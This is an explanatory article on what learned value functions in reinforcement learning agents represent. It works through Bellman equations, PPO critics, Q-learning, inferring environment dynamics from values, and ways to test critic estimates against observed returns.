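# What learned value functions represent and how to test them in reinforcement learning agents

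## What a value function is trained to predict

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Many agents contain a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from the current situation. In most recent agents, the value function is a neural network. It learns its estimates from experience rather than from rules a programmer wrote, so nobody can know in advance what the network has learned.

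In the game Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft, the agent receives a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or defeating a zombie, and a reward of plus or minus 0.1 when its health rises or falls. One chain of achievements ends in a diamond, which the agent can mine only with an iron pickaxe. Suppose a diamond comes into view while the agent has no iron pickaxe. If the value estimate rises, it could mean that the network has only linked diamonds with reward. If the estimate rises only when the agent also holds the pickaxe, the network may have learned that mining a diamond requires one. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) tested a trained agent in this way in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*. Judging any such result requires knowing what number the network should output.

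### Reward, return and value

At each time step, the environment is in some state s. The agent takes an action a according to its policy π, which assigns a probability to every action in every state. The environment then produces a reward r and moves to a next state s′. The transition dynamics p(s′ | s, a) are the probabilities of the possible next states, given the current state and action.

The return is the sum of all rewards from a given step on, with later rewards counting for less:

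Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calculates that with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. Murphy also describes a corridor of cells with a goal at one end that gives a reward of 1. At γ = 0, only the move that enters the goal has any value. At γ = 1, every move has a value of 1 because the agent can always turn round and reach the goal later, so the agent cannot use the values to choose a direction. At γ = 0.9, the values increase towards the goal and favour the shortest path.

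The value of a state is the expected return from that state when the agent follows its policy. The action value is the expected return when the agent first takes a particular action and follows the policy afterwards:

V(s) = E[ Gₜ | sₜ = s, policy π ]

Q(s, a) = E[ Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a, then policy π ]

The advantage of an action, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better or worse the action is than what the policy does on average in that state.

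These quantities are easy to compute in a toy version of the diamond problem with two states. In the first, "unequipped", the agent fetches a pickaxe, which brings no reward and leads to the second state, "equipped". There the agent mines the diamond with probability 0.8, for a reward of 1, or walks into lava with probability 0.2, for a reward of 0. Either event ends the episode. The value of "equipped" is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. With γ = 0.9, the value of "unequipped" is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. In the "equipped" state, mining has an action value of 1 and an advantage of +0.2. Walking into lava has an action value of 0 and an advantage of −0.8.

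The step from 0.8 to 0.72 is an instance of the Bellman equation. In words, the value of a state equals the reward expected on the next step plus the discounted value of the state expected after it. In symbols:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Here R(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s. A second version of the equation, for the best possible policy, replaces the average over actions with a maximum. Both versions contain the transition probabilities p, so correct values depend on the rules of the environment. One might therefore hope to find traces of those rules in a network that predicts value well.

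### Training towards returns and towards the next estimate

If the transition probabilities and rewards are known, a computer can solve the Bellman equation directly with dynamic programming methods. Usually they are unknown, and the agent can learn only from its own experience.

One way to learn is to wait until the episode ends, add up the discounted rewards, and move the estimate part of the way towards that observed return. This is Monte Carlo learning:

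V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + η [ Gₜ − V(sₜ) ]

The learning rate η sets the size of the move. The other way, temporal-difference learning, uses the next estimate as a stand-in for the rewards that have not yet arrived:

V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + η δₜ, where δₜ = rₜ + γ V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

The temporal-difference error, δₜ, is positive when a step turns out better than estimated and negative when it turns out worse.

Suppose the current estimates in the toy problem are 0.5 for "unequipped" and 0.6 for "equipped", and the agent fetches the pickaxe and mines the diamond. The observed return from the start is 0.9, so the Monte Carlo error there is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The temporal-difference error for the same step is only 0 + 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.04, because the estimate for "equipped" is still too low. The temporal-difference error for the second step is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, which raises the estimate for "equipped", and later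 episodes pass that increase back to "unequipped". With the estimates held fixed, the Monte Carlo error at a step always equals the discounted sum of the temporal-difference errors from that step onward, which here is 0.04 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.4.

Monte Carlo targets vary widely from one episode to the next because each observed return adds up many random events, and the agent can't learn until the episode ends. Temporal-difference targets vary less, but they include any error in the estimated value of the next state. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats both methods, along with dynamic programming, as the basis of current methods. For example, deep Q-networks learn from temporal-difference targets, and PPO often computes its advantage estimates from temporal-difference errors.

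### The critic in PPO, and how Q-learning differs

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is an actor-critic method. The actor is the policy, which selects actions. The critic is the network, or the output of a network shared with the policy, that estimates V while the policy trains. Training uses the critic's estimate as a baseline, making an action more likely if it led to a higher return than the critic predicted and less likely if the return was lower.

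To turn the critic's estimates into advantages, PPO commonly uses a formula that Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, analysed:

Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ) δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far ahead the sum effectively reaches. At λ = 0 the sum includes only the first temporal-difference error, and at λ = 1 it equals the observed return minus the critic's estimate. For the first step of the toy episode above, λ = 0 gives 0.04, λ = 1 gives 0.4, and λ = 0.8 gives 0.04 + 0.72 × 0.4 = 0.328. A λ below 1 reduces noise and introduces systematic error, or bias, only to the extent that the critic is inaccurate. Schulman and colleagues warn in the 2015 analysis that bias can lead training to a poor solution even with unlimited data.

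*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes an algorithm, PPO, that begins each round by running the current policy for a fixed number of steps in several copies of the environment. It computes an advantage for every step, then makes several passes over the data to adjust the policy. Once an action's probability has moved more than a set proportion from its old value, for example 20 percent, a clipping rule removes the incentive to push it further. The critic trains on the same data by minimising the squared difference between its estimate and a target. In common implementations, the target is the old estimate plus the advantage estimate. If the policy and the critic share a network, the algorithm minimises both losses together, so the critic's training also shapes the features the policy uses.

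Naderi and colleagues used γ = 0.99, λ = 0.8 and segments of 64 steps for their Crafter agent. With these settings, a temporal-difference error ten steps ahead has a weight of about 0.1 in the advantage. Rewards beyond the end of a segment affect the advantage only through the critic's estimate of the last state's value. The reward for a distant diamond therefore affects the estimated value of an early state mostly through a long series of intermediate estimates, over many rounds of training.

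Q-learning gives value a more direct role in choosing actions. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network that takes in recent screen images and outputs a value for each available action. The agent picks the action with the highest value, except when it explores with a random move. Training moves Q(s, a) towards r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′), the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. An error in these values can change behaviour immediately by giving the wrong action the highest value, whereas an error in a PPO critic can affect behaviour only through training. Once training ends, deleting a separate critic network would not change how the agent plays.

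### What follows from the definition

A state's value depends on the policy the agent follows, including that policy's mistakes. In the toy problem, "unequipped" is worth 0.72 because the agent falls into lava a fifth of the time. If the agent never fell in, the same state would be worth 0.9 under the same rules. A low estimate in front of a diamond can therefore be accurate if the agent is clumsy. The correct value also shifts during training because the policy keeps changing, even though the rules stay fixed. Q-learning is a partial exception because it is "off-policy", meaning that it learns the values of the greedy policy, which always takes the highest-valued action, while the agent behaves in a more exploratory way. If the agent walked into lava only because of random exploration, Q-learning's estimate would approach 0.9.

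The value of a diamond also depends on the policy. An agent without a pickaxe may still be able to make one and come back. If it succeeds half the time and needs 50 steps, the diamond is worth 0.5 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.30, and an accurate critic should raise its estimate by roughly that much when the diamond appears. The rule "no pickaxe, no diamond" leaves out this later reward because it covers only what the agent can do now.

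A value combines the size, probability and timing of expected rewards into a single number. At γ = 0.9, a value of 0.72 could mean an 80 percent chance of a reward of 1 one step later, a certain reward of 0.8 one step later, or a certain reward of 0.72 at once. The discount is also ambiguous. Murphy points out that discounting by γ amounts to assuming a probability of 1 − γ that the interaction will end at each step. Naderi and colleagues suggest that representing a rich state with one scalar may be too restrictive, and propose a vector of values instead.

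The network also has to compute this number from the agent's observations, which may not show the full state. Murphy's example is an image of a door that could be in many different places in a building. The Crafter agent sees only part of its map and has no memory of earlier steps, so its critic can at best predict the average value of all the situations that look the same.

The value function also differs from the reward function. In the toy problem, picking up the pickaxe brings no reward but leads to a state with a value of 0.8, while mining the diamond brings a reward of 1 and ends the episode, leaving a value of 0. Different reward functions can also produce the same behaviour with different values. Reward shaping, for example, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at every step, where Φ is any function of the state. This lowers every state's value by Φ(s) but doesn't change the advantages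 or the best policy. If Φ equals the original value function, the new value is zero everywhere. In the toy problem, the rewards become 0 for fetching the pickaxe, 0.2 for mining and −0.8 for lava. The agent has the same reasons to mine the diamond as before, although both states now have a value of 0.

Learned values predict the reward used in training, which may differ from the score a spectator sees. Mnih and colleagues set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 while training on Atari games. Their network's values therefore predict discounted scoring events, without distinguishing small rewards from large ones.

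### Learning with and without a model

PPO and Q-learning are model-free, meaning they learn from sampled experience without building an explicit estimate of how the environment works. A model-based method first learns a world model, an internal representation it can use to predict the next states and rewards that result from actions. It then uses those predictions to work out a policy or to search ahead before acting.

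The boundary is less sharp than the names suggest. Suppose an agent has a record of ten episodes from the toy problem. One starts unequipped, passes through "equipped" and ends in lava. The other nine start equipped, and eight of them end with the diamond. Monte Carlo learning, repeated on this record until its values settle, gives "unequipped" a value of 0, since the only return observed from there was 0. Temporal-difference learning gives 0.72, because "equipped" led to the diamond in eight cases out of ten and "unequipped" led to "equipped". Estimating the transition probabilities from the record and then solving the Bellman equation also gives 0.72. With a separate table entry for each state, temporal-difference learning on a fixed record always reaches the same values as the fitted model, though it never stores a model. This is not guaranteed with neural networks, and Q-learning with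 them can diverge.

Naderi and colleagues make the stronger claim that a neural critic must learn the dynamics of its environment to predict return well, and so develops an implicit world model even though it isn't directly trained to do so. Good predictions alone cannot establish this, as the toy problem shows. Its finished value table holds two correct values, 0.72 and 0.8, but nobody could work out from them that fetching the pickaxe leads from one state to the other.

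## What value estimates can and cannot reveal about the environment's rules

If an analyst knows that fetching a pickaxe brings no reward, that γ is 0.9 and that each action has only one possible outcome, they can work out from the toy problem's two values where fetching leads. Dividing 0.72 by 0.9 gives 0.8, and "equipped" is the only state with that value. How much a value function reveals about the rules therefore depends on what the analyst already knows. It also depends on what counts as having learned the rules.

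### Four claims about what a critic has learned

People use the term "world model" in different ways. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) includes predictive dynamics models, generative video models and learned simulators, and adds that even a policy can count as containing an implicit model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model more narrowly, as an approximation of the transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a) with a known error bound. A network that only represents the current state, such as the positions of pieces on a board, does not meet this definition because that representation is not enough to predict the result of a move.

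Four claims about a critic, in rising order of strength, often go under the same name:

- The estimate correlates with return. It tends to be high in situations that more reward follows.
- The estimate responds to combinations of features as the rules require. A diamond raises it by more when the agent holds an iron pickaxe.
- An analyst can recover the transitions from the estimates, and so work out which state follows from a given state and action.
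- The estimates adjust when rewards or rules change, including in states far from the change, before the agent has travelled the path between them again.

A critic can satisfy each of these criteria without satisfying the next. If agents that reach diamonds usually carry an iron pickaxe, a value estimate that rises at the sight of any diamond will correlate with return, even though the network ignores the pickaxe. A table with four entries, one for each combination of diamond or no diamond and pickaxe or no pickaxe, can respond correctly to the combination but contains no information about what mining does to the diamond or the agent's inventory. The difference between recovering transitions and adjusting to change is harder to see, and explaining it takes some mathematics.

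### Looking up the next state

Adamczyk (2025), in *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, turned the Bellman equation around to get the next state out of it. For action values, the equation is:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

If the dynamics are deterministic, only one next state is possible, and the sum reduces to V(s′). Rearranging gives:

V(s′) = [ Q(s, a) − r(s, a) ] / γ

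In a deterministic environment, an analyst who knows the reward and the discount factor can subtract the reward from an action's Q-value and divide by the discount factor to get the value of the next state. The analyst can then search the list of state values for the state that matches. The method works for any policy, as long as Q and V belong to the same one.

Suppose an action has Q = 0.81 and brings no reward, with γ = 0.9. The next state must have a value of 0.81 / 0.9 = 0.9. If only one state has that value, the action must lead there. But if a spot beside a tunnel and a spot beside a lake are both worth 0.9, the action could lead to either.

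A second value function, trained for another goal in the same environment, can break the tie. Suppose the second goal is to drink water, and for that goal the same action has Q = 0.54 and gives no reward. The next state must then be worth 0.6 for that goal. If the lakeside is worth 0.6 and the tunnel 0.2, the action leads to the lakeside. Each value function yields its own set of candidates, and the true next state must be in every set. Adamczyk also suggests discarding candidates too far away to reach in one step if the environment permits only short moves.

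Learned values contain errors, so the match will rarely be exact. Let δ be the smallest gap between the true values of any two states (a different quantity from the temporal-difference error δₜ), and suppose that no estimate is wrong by more than ε. In the worst case, the estimate for the higher of two neighbouring values is too low by ε and the other is too high by ε, which shrinks the gap to δ − 2ε. The calculated value of the next state is also uncertain. Dividing by γ magnifies the error in Q to ε/γ in either direction, a range 2ε/γ wide. The lookup is safe if the remaining gap is wider than that range:

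ε < δ / (2/γ + 2)

With a gap of δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the estimates must be accurate to within about 0.024, roughly a quarter of the gap. In a continuous state space, the slope of the value function takes the place of the gap. If the value changes by at least 0.1 per metre, γ is 0.9 and the estimates are accurate to within 0.02, Adamczyk's bound determines the next position to within about 0.42 metres. Where the value function is flat, the bound does not narrow down the next position.

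Adamczyk tested the discrete version on an empty 5×5 grid with four moves, a random reward in each cell and γ = 0.99. With values calculated to high precision, the lookup returned the correct next state for every cell and move. Adamczyk then stopped the calculation early to introduce errors, and averaged the results over 20 sets of random rewards with nearly equal gaps. The lookup tolerated larger errors when the gap was wider, in line with the bound.

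The experiment checks the algebra in a world of 25 states, and the requirement for distinct values is much harder to meet in larger worlds. The achievements in Crafter are worth 22 points in total, so only about 220 states could have values spaced 0.1 apart, and the game has vastly more states than that. An analyst could still use the method to choose among a few candidates, but not to search the whole game.

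The method needs Q, but a PPO critic outputs V. If the policy always takes the same action in a given state, V(s) equals the value of that action, and the analyst can look up where it leads. The actions the policy never takes remain unknown. If the policy mixes its actions, as it does in "equipped", V alone does not determine the value of any one of them. The analyst could compute a Q by running the simulator for one step and adding the reward to the discounted value estimate for the next state, but that would use the transition the analyst wanted to infer. A deep Q-network avoids this problem because it outputs a value for every action.

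A successful lookup shows only that the value estimates contain the information. The analyst supplies the reward function, the discount factor and a complete list of states, and does the division. A table of accurate action values would pass just as well as a network with a detailed internal simulation, so the analyst cannot use this test to distinguish them.

### Different rules with the same values

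The lookup also depends on deterministic dynamics. Suppose the toy problem has three kinds of pickaxe. Holding a good one is worth 1, an ordinary one 0.8 and a poor one 0.6. In one version of the environment, fetching always produces an ordinary pickaxe. In another, it produces a good or a poor one with equal probability. The expected value after fetching is 0.8 in both versions, so the action value of fetching is 0.72 in both, and all other values are also the same. The lookup would therefore return "ordinary pickaxe" in both versions, which would be wrong in the second.

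*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) gives a general account of such cases. It uses the Bellman update, which takes an assignment of numbers to states and replaces each number with the expected reward plus the discounted number expected at the next state. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of assignments if they produce the same update for every policy and assignment in those sets. Adding policies or assignments can only shrink the set of models equivalent to the true one, and with enough of both, only the true model remains.

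A single critic supplies far too few equations to determine the transition probabilities of a typical stochastic environment. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 100 state-action pairs. Each pair has 20 transition probabilities that must sum to 1, which leaves 19 free numbers per pair and 1,900 in total. One critic for one policy supplies one Bellman equation per state, or 20 equations, and a full table of action values supplies 100. Adamczyk's method can work with so few because in a deterministic environment each pair leads to only one of the 20 states, and one equation can be enough to identify that state.

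Grimm and colleagues proved in 2020 that m independent policies and k independent assignments of numbers to states leave at most |S|(|S||A| − mk) free dimensions, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. In the example, the limit for one policy and 20 assignments is 20 × (100 − 20) = 1,600. Experience from one policy cannot determine what the other actions do, however many quantities the agent predicts. Five policies that differ from one another in every state, with the same 20 assignments, reduce the limit to zero.

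These assignments can be any numbers, but a critic learns only value functions. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, therefore asked which models give the correct value function for each policy. Several models usually met this requirement, even when it covered every possible policy. This is partly because some features of an environment have no influence on reward. If clouds drift across the background of a game and never affect the score, a model can have them drift backwards or vanish without changing any values.

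In the same paper, Grimm and colleagues proved that the best policy in any of these remaining models is also a best policy in the real environment. Perfect play is therefore no evidence that an agent has the right model of everything around it. They regard this as an advantage, because an agent with limited capacity can leave out whatever doesn't affect value. They argue that MuZero, a program that plans with a learned model, works roughly this way.

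For critics, the result weakens the argument by Naderi and colleagues that a network must learn the dynamics to predict return well. A critic needs to capture only the differences in dynamics that change the return, and several sets of dynamics may predict the return equally well. A fair test of a critic should therefore concentrate on rules that affect reward and not penalize the critic for ignoring the clouds.

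### Values and policies for many goals

When one value function leaves the environment's rules underdetermined, an agent can learn many. In *World Value Functions*, Nangue Tasse, Rosman and James (2022) trained an agent to estimate a separate action value for each goal it might pursue. The agent receives its task's normal rewards, plus a large penalty if the episode ends anywhere other than at the goal it was pursuing. If every state can be a goal, each state-action pair has as many Bellman equations as there are possible next states, and solving them together gives the transition probabilities.

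Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested this in Four Rooms, a small grid divided by walls. Each move gives a reward of -0.1, and a "done" action ends the episode, with a reward of 10 if the agent is in the right place. Ordinary Q-learning was enough to learn the values. When they solved the equations over the whole grid, some of the inferred moves were wrong because the values were not close to optimal for every state and goal. Restricting the equations to neighbouring cells fixed this, but it assumes that the agent can't jump across the grid. They also used the inferred moves for planning during training. Early in training, the inferences were bad enough to harm learning, so the agent planned only with those that satisfied the Bellman equations almost exactly.

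The proofs in *World Value Functions* cover only deterministic environments. The vector of values that Naderi and colleagues propose for future critics would help reveal the environment's rules because each component adds an equation, as each extra goal does in *World Value Functions*. A vector of state values alone would still not give a separate value for each action.

Richens and colleagues reached a related conclusion without using values at all. They considered an agent that receives a goal as input and chooses actions to achieve it. The goals can be sequences of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences, and the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − f times the best possible, where f is its maximum failure rate. The environment must have finitely many states and at least two actions, its rules must stay constant, and every state must be reachable from every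 other. The agent sees the full state and acts deterministically. Richens and colleagues proved that the policy of any such agent determines the transition probabilities p to within:

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − f)) )

The proof works by offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose an action reaches a certain state with probability 0.8, and the agent must try it ten times. The agent can commit to getting at most k successes or more than k, and its first move shows which it chose. For k = 7, the chance of more than seven successes is 68 percent, so the best agent bets on more. For k = 8, the chance of more than eight is 38 percent, so it bets on at most eight. From the switch at eight out of ten, an observer can estimate the probability as about 0.8 without seeing inside the agent or knowing how it was trained.

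For a transition with probability p = 0.8 and an agent with a failure rate of 10 percent, the error bound is 0.19 for n = 11 and 0.06 for n = 101. The policies of agents that handle longer sequences must therefore contain more accurate information about transitions. For a rare event with p = 0.01, however, the bound at n = 101 is 0.015, which is too loose to distinguish the event from an impossible one.

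An agent with a short horizon can act optimally even though its policy contains no information about the transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues proved this for agents that must reach every goal immediately after their first action. Value functions have a similar limit at γ = 0, where the action value equals the immediate reward and inverting the Bellman equation would require dividing by zero.

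The theorem assumes that the agent is competent at every goal up to the given depth, which real agents rarely are. Richens and colleagues tested agents that break this assumption, training them on random experience in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the transitions with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer sequences.

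Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the proof to agents that randomise, provided the failure rate is below one half, and to agents that see only part of the state. The second extension applies even to an agent that sees nothing. Cifuentes explains that this is possible because the goals refer to the true states, so a blind agent can achieve one without knowing it has done so. After placing its bet, the agent can do no better than wander at random, and only the bet requires knowledge of the probabilities. If the goals referred to observations instead, an optimal agent might not need to know the underlying world. Cifuentes also warns that the result might fail if the agent had to reach its goals quickly. Discounted values impose that kind of time pressure.

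None of this transfers directly to a PPO agent trained on one game. Such an agent takes no goal as input, so we cannot offer it the bets. The theorem also concerns the policy, while the critic is a separate output. Richens and colleagues note that they prove a model is present in the policy, not that the agent plans with it.

They also compare two kinds of flexibility. An agent needs the transition probabilities to pursue new goals in a fixed environment, but to cope with changes to the environment itself it needs to know more, including which features cause which. If two features of the state always change together, the transition probabilities may be compatible with either one causing the other. An agent can plan well without knowing which is the cause until something changes only one of them.

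### Changing the rewards or the rules

Psychologists have long studied how animals respond to such changes, in experiments that go back to Edward Tolman's work with rats in mazes. An animal learns a maze, then learns about one local change without walking the whole route again. The experimenter returns the animal to the start and records its first choice. In a reward revaluation test, the amount of reward at some place changes. In a transition revaluation test, the connections between places change, for example because a barrier blocks a corridor.

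An agent that stores only finished values fails both tests, because the stored value of the starting point changes only after new journeys from there. An agent with a one-step model of the maze can pass both by recalculating. Between these two lies the successor representation, a table that stores how often the agent expects to visit each state in future, with later visits discounted:

M(s, s′) = expected discounted number of visits to s′, starting from s and following the policy

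The value of a state is then the sum, over all states, of expected visits multiplied by the average immediate reward w in each:

V(s) = Σₛ′ M(s, s′) w(s′)

For example, we can add a "camp" state to the toy problem, one step before "unequipped". Starting from camp, the discounted number of visits is 1 for camp, 0.9 for "unequipped" and 0.81 for "equipped". The only reward comes in "equipped" and averages 0.8, so the value of camp is 0.81 × 0.8 = 0.648.

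If the reward for the diamond doubles and the agent learns this by being placed directly in "equipped" a few times, the average reward there rises to 1.6. The value of camp immediately becomes 0.81 × 1.6 = 1.296, which is correct. In a table of stored values, camp would still be worth 0.648.

Now suppose we restore the old reward and instead change a rule, so that trying to fetch a pickaxe ends the episode with nothing. We place the agent in "unequipped" until it has learned this. The table's row for "unequipped" changes, but the row for camp still contains 0.81 expected visits to "equipped", so camp keeps its value of 0.648 even though the correct value is now 0. An agent with a one-step model would calculate 0 at once.

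Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, simulated both tests in grid mazes. In the reward test, an agent explored at random and then received a reward at one location, without walking there. An agent with a successor representation took the shortest route on its first attempt. An agent with stored values failed, even with one step of lookahead. In the transition test, a barrier closed the usual route, and the agent with the successor representation walked towards the barrier anyway. Russek and colleagues tried a wide range of parameter settings, and none enabled a failing method to pass. The tests therefore detect a difference in what an agent stores, not just in how fast it learns.

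The successor representation also shows that an analyst may be able to recover transition probabilities from what an agent has learned even if the agent doesn't adjust when they change. If T is the matrix of one-step transition probabilities under the policy and I is the identity matrix, the successor representation is M = (I − γT)⁻¹. An analyst with a complete and accurate M can calculate every transition probability under that policy using T = (I − M⁻¹)/γ. The agent still walks into the barrier because its procedure for choosing actions doesn't include this calculation.

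A third test, policy revaluation, changes a reward so that the agent should take a different route. Suppose an unequipped agent has always gone from camp to fetch a pickaxe, and a large reward now appears at a nearby lake. The old policy never visits the lake, so the expected number of visits to it from camp is 0, and the new reward adds nothing to the value of camp.

| What the agent stores | After a change of reward on its usual route | After a change of transitions | After a reward that calls for a new route |
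|---|---|---|---|
| Finished values | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Successor representation | Adjusts | Fails | Fails |
| One-step model | Adjusts | Adjusts | Adjusts |

The third test, policy revaluation, helps rule out another explanation: an agent with a complete model might seem worse at transition changes because it learns about transitions more slowly than about rewards. In policy revaluation, the agent only has to learn about a reward, so slow learning of transitions would not impair its performance. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* reports all three tests with 130 low-risk drinkers. It also reports simulations of this explanation, using a model-based agent with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions.

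People do not match any single row of the table. They adjust more often to changed rewards than to changed transitions or policies, but they adjust to all three more often than chance errors would explain, which suggests that they use a mixture of methods. Researchers still disagree about the details. Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025), in *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, consider the evidence that people use a successor representation substantial, but write that nobody yet knows how people acquire it. In the maze experiments of *Adaptive integration of model-based and model-free strategies in human reinforcement learning*, combinations of model-based and model-free learning explained behaviour better than successor representations did.

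Reward is not normally an input to a neural critic, so changing the reward has no effect on a critic whose weights are frozen. To apply these tests, the experimenter has to retrain the critic on experience from near the change and then examine its estimates for earlier states. Those estimates might change simply because the states look alike and share features, whereas estimates in a table could not change without new journeys from the earlier states. A better comparison would include a state that looks similar but leads elsewhere. If the estimate falls only in the state that leads to the change, resemblance is a less likely explanation.

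A barrier that the agent can see, by contrast, changes the observation but not the rules, so a critic that has learned how walls affect movement can lower its estimate immediately, without retraining. Naderi and colleagues' tests on the Crafter critic also changed what the network saw while keeping the game's rules the same.

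## Checking the estimates against the rewards that follow

Suppose a critic lowers its estimate by 0.3 when a wall appears between the agent and a diamond. That change is correct if the wall reduces the agent's return by 0.3, which an analyst can measure by letting the agent play on. The same measurement shows whether the critic's estimates predict return at all. If they don't, an explanation of what they represent will mostly explain the critic's errors.

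### Running the policy forward from saved states

The analyst starts from a checkpoint, a copy of the networks at one point in training, and freezes the policy and the critic so that neither learns during the test. The analyst runs the frozen policy for new episodes and saves a sample of states with the critic's estimate for each. The analyst then restores the simulator to each saved state many times, lets the policy continue with fresh random numbers, and averages the discounted returns. This average is a Monte Carlo estimate of the state's true value under that policy.

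The average is itself uncertain. If returns from a state have a standard deviation of σ, the average of n continuations has a standard error of σ/√n. With a standard deviation of 2, 100 continuations give a standard error of 2/√100 = 0.2, which is small enough to detect an error of 1 in the critic's estimate but not an error of 0.1. Halving the standard error takes four times as many continuations, so reaching 0.05 would take 1,600.

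The amount of computation needed depends on how long the episodes are. In *Zero Collapse*, Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026) checked a critic in a simulated auction with one step left to play. They could run 50,000 continuations from each state, which gave a standard error of about 0.001. In a game where each continuation lasts 500 steps, running just 100 continuations from each of 1,000 states takes 50 million steps.

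An analyst needs only two continuations per state to estimate the critic's typical error across states, rather than its error in each one. If their returns are G₁ and G₂ and the critic's estimate is V̂, the expected value of (G₁ − V̂)(G₂ − V̂) is exactly the squared error of the estimate, because the random parts of the two returns are independent and cancel on average. Averaging this product over many states gives the mean squared error. Squaring the difference between a single return and the estimate would also count the variance of the returns as error, so if returns from each state had a standard deviation of 2, even a perfect critic would appear to have a mean squared error of 4.

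The continuations have to match the conditions of training, including the discount factor and any clipping or rescaling of rewards. The agent must also keep sampling its actions from the policy. In the toy problem, "equipped" is worth only 0.8 because the agent sometimes walks into lava. If the analyst makes the agent always take its most probable action, every continuation returns 1, and the critic's accurate estimate of 0.8 looks too low.

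Restoring the simulator also holds fixed things the agent cannot see, such as a diamond just outside the Crafter agent's view. A large error in one such state is not a flaw in the critic, so the estimate should be compared with the average return over many states that look the same to the agent. Exact matches are rare, so analysts group states by their estimates instead.

### Calibration and explained variance

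A calibration plot compares the critic's estimates with the returns that follow. The analyst groups states with similar estimates, for example 0.6 to 0.7, and plots each group's average return against its average estimate. If the critic is well calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. The plot needs only one continuation per state, so it also works in environments where the analyst can't restore a saved state. Returns from the same episode include many of the same rewards, so the error bars should treat episodes, rather than states, as independent observations.

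The shape of the plot shows which later tests are reliable. If every estimate is too high by the same amount, the differences between states are still correct, so a test that changes one feature and records the change in the estimate still works. If the points form a line with the wrong slope, the critic still ranks the groups correctly but exaggerates or understates the differences between them. A test of ordering could still work, but dividing the estimate into amounts expected from different rewards would give the wrong amounts.

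Good calibration does not show that the critic can tell states apart. Suppose the agent succeeds 90 percent of the time from half of all states and 10 percent of the time from the other half, with a reward of 1 for success. A critic that outputs 0.5 everywhere is perfectly calibrated and completely uninformative. Explained variance detects this problem:

explained variance = 1 − Var(G − V̂) / Var(G)

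A score of 1 means the estimates account for all the variation in returns, and 0 means they do no better than a constant. The score is negative if the errors vary more than the returns.

In the example, half of all attempts succeed, so the variance of the returns is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The critic that always outputs 0.5 scores 0. A perfect critic outputs 0.9 for half of the states and 0.1 for the other half. Chance still affects whether each attempt succeeds, which leaves a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 in both halves. The perfect critic therefore scores 1 − 0.09/0.25 = 0.64, and no critic can do better on fresh episodes.

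A score of 0.6 would therefore be excellent here but poor in an environment where every outcome is predictable. Running the agent repeatedly from the same states shows how much returns vary when the starting state is fixed, which determines the highest possible score. Explained variance also does not detect constant errors. Adding 10 to every estimate leaves the score unchanged, so a report should also include the average error.

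### Ranking good states above bad ones

Some tests use only the order of the estimates. For outcomes that are either success or failure, the usual ranking measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Random estimates give an AUC of about 0.5. In the example above, the perfect critic has an AUC of 0.90. A critic that outputs 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.9 and 0.1 has the same AUC, although its explained variance is only 0.28.

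In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked several of these measures while training a language model on mathematics problems with PPO. Here the state is the text so far, each action adds a piece of text called a token, and the reward is 1 if the final answer is correct. They set both γ and λ to 1, so the critic's target at every token was the final reward and its ideal output was the probability of a correct answer. Explained variance began at −32, meaning that the variance of the critic's errors was 33 times that of the outcomes, and rose to about 0.55 after 800 training steps. Li and colleagues also used nine checkpoints of the critic to score solutions from ten versions of the policy, with 16,384 solutions from each. The AUC rose from 0.913 at the earliest checkpoint to 0.965.

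Much of this success came from recognising which problems were hard. The overall AUC was already 0.958 after 256 tokens of a solution. When Li and colleagues compared only attempts at the same problem, the AUC was close to chance at the start, reached 0.60 after 1,024 tokens and rose to 0.84 after 4,096. The critic therefore did respond to the quality of the reasoning, but later than one would conclude from the overall AUC.

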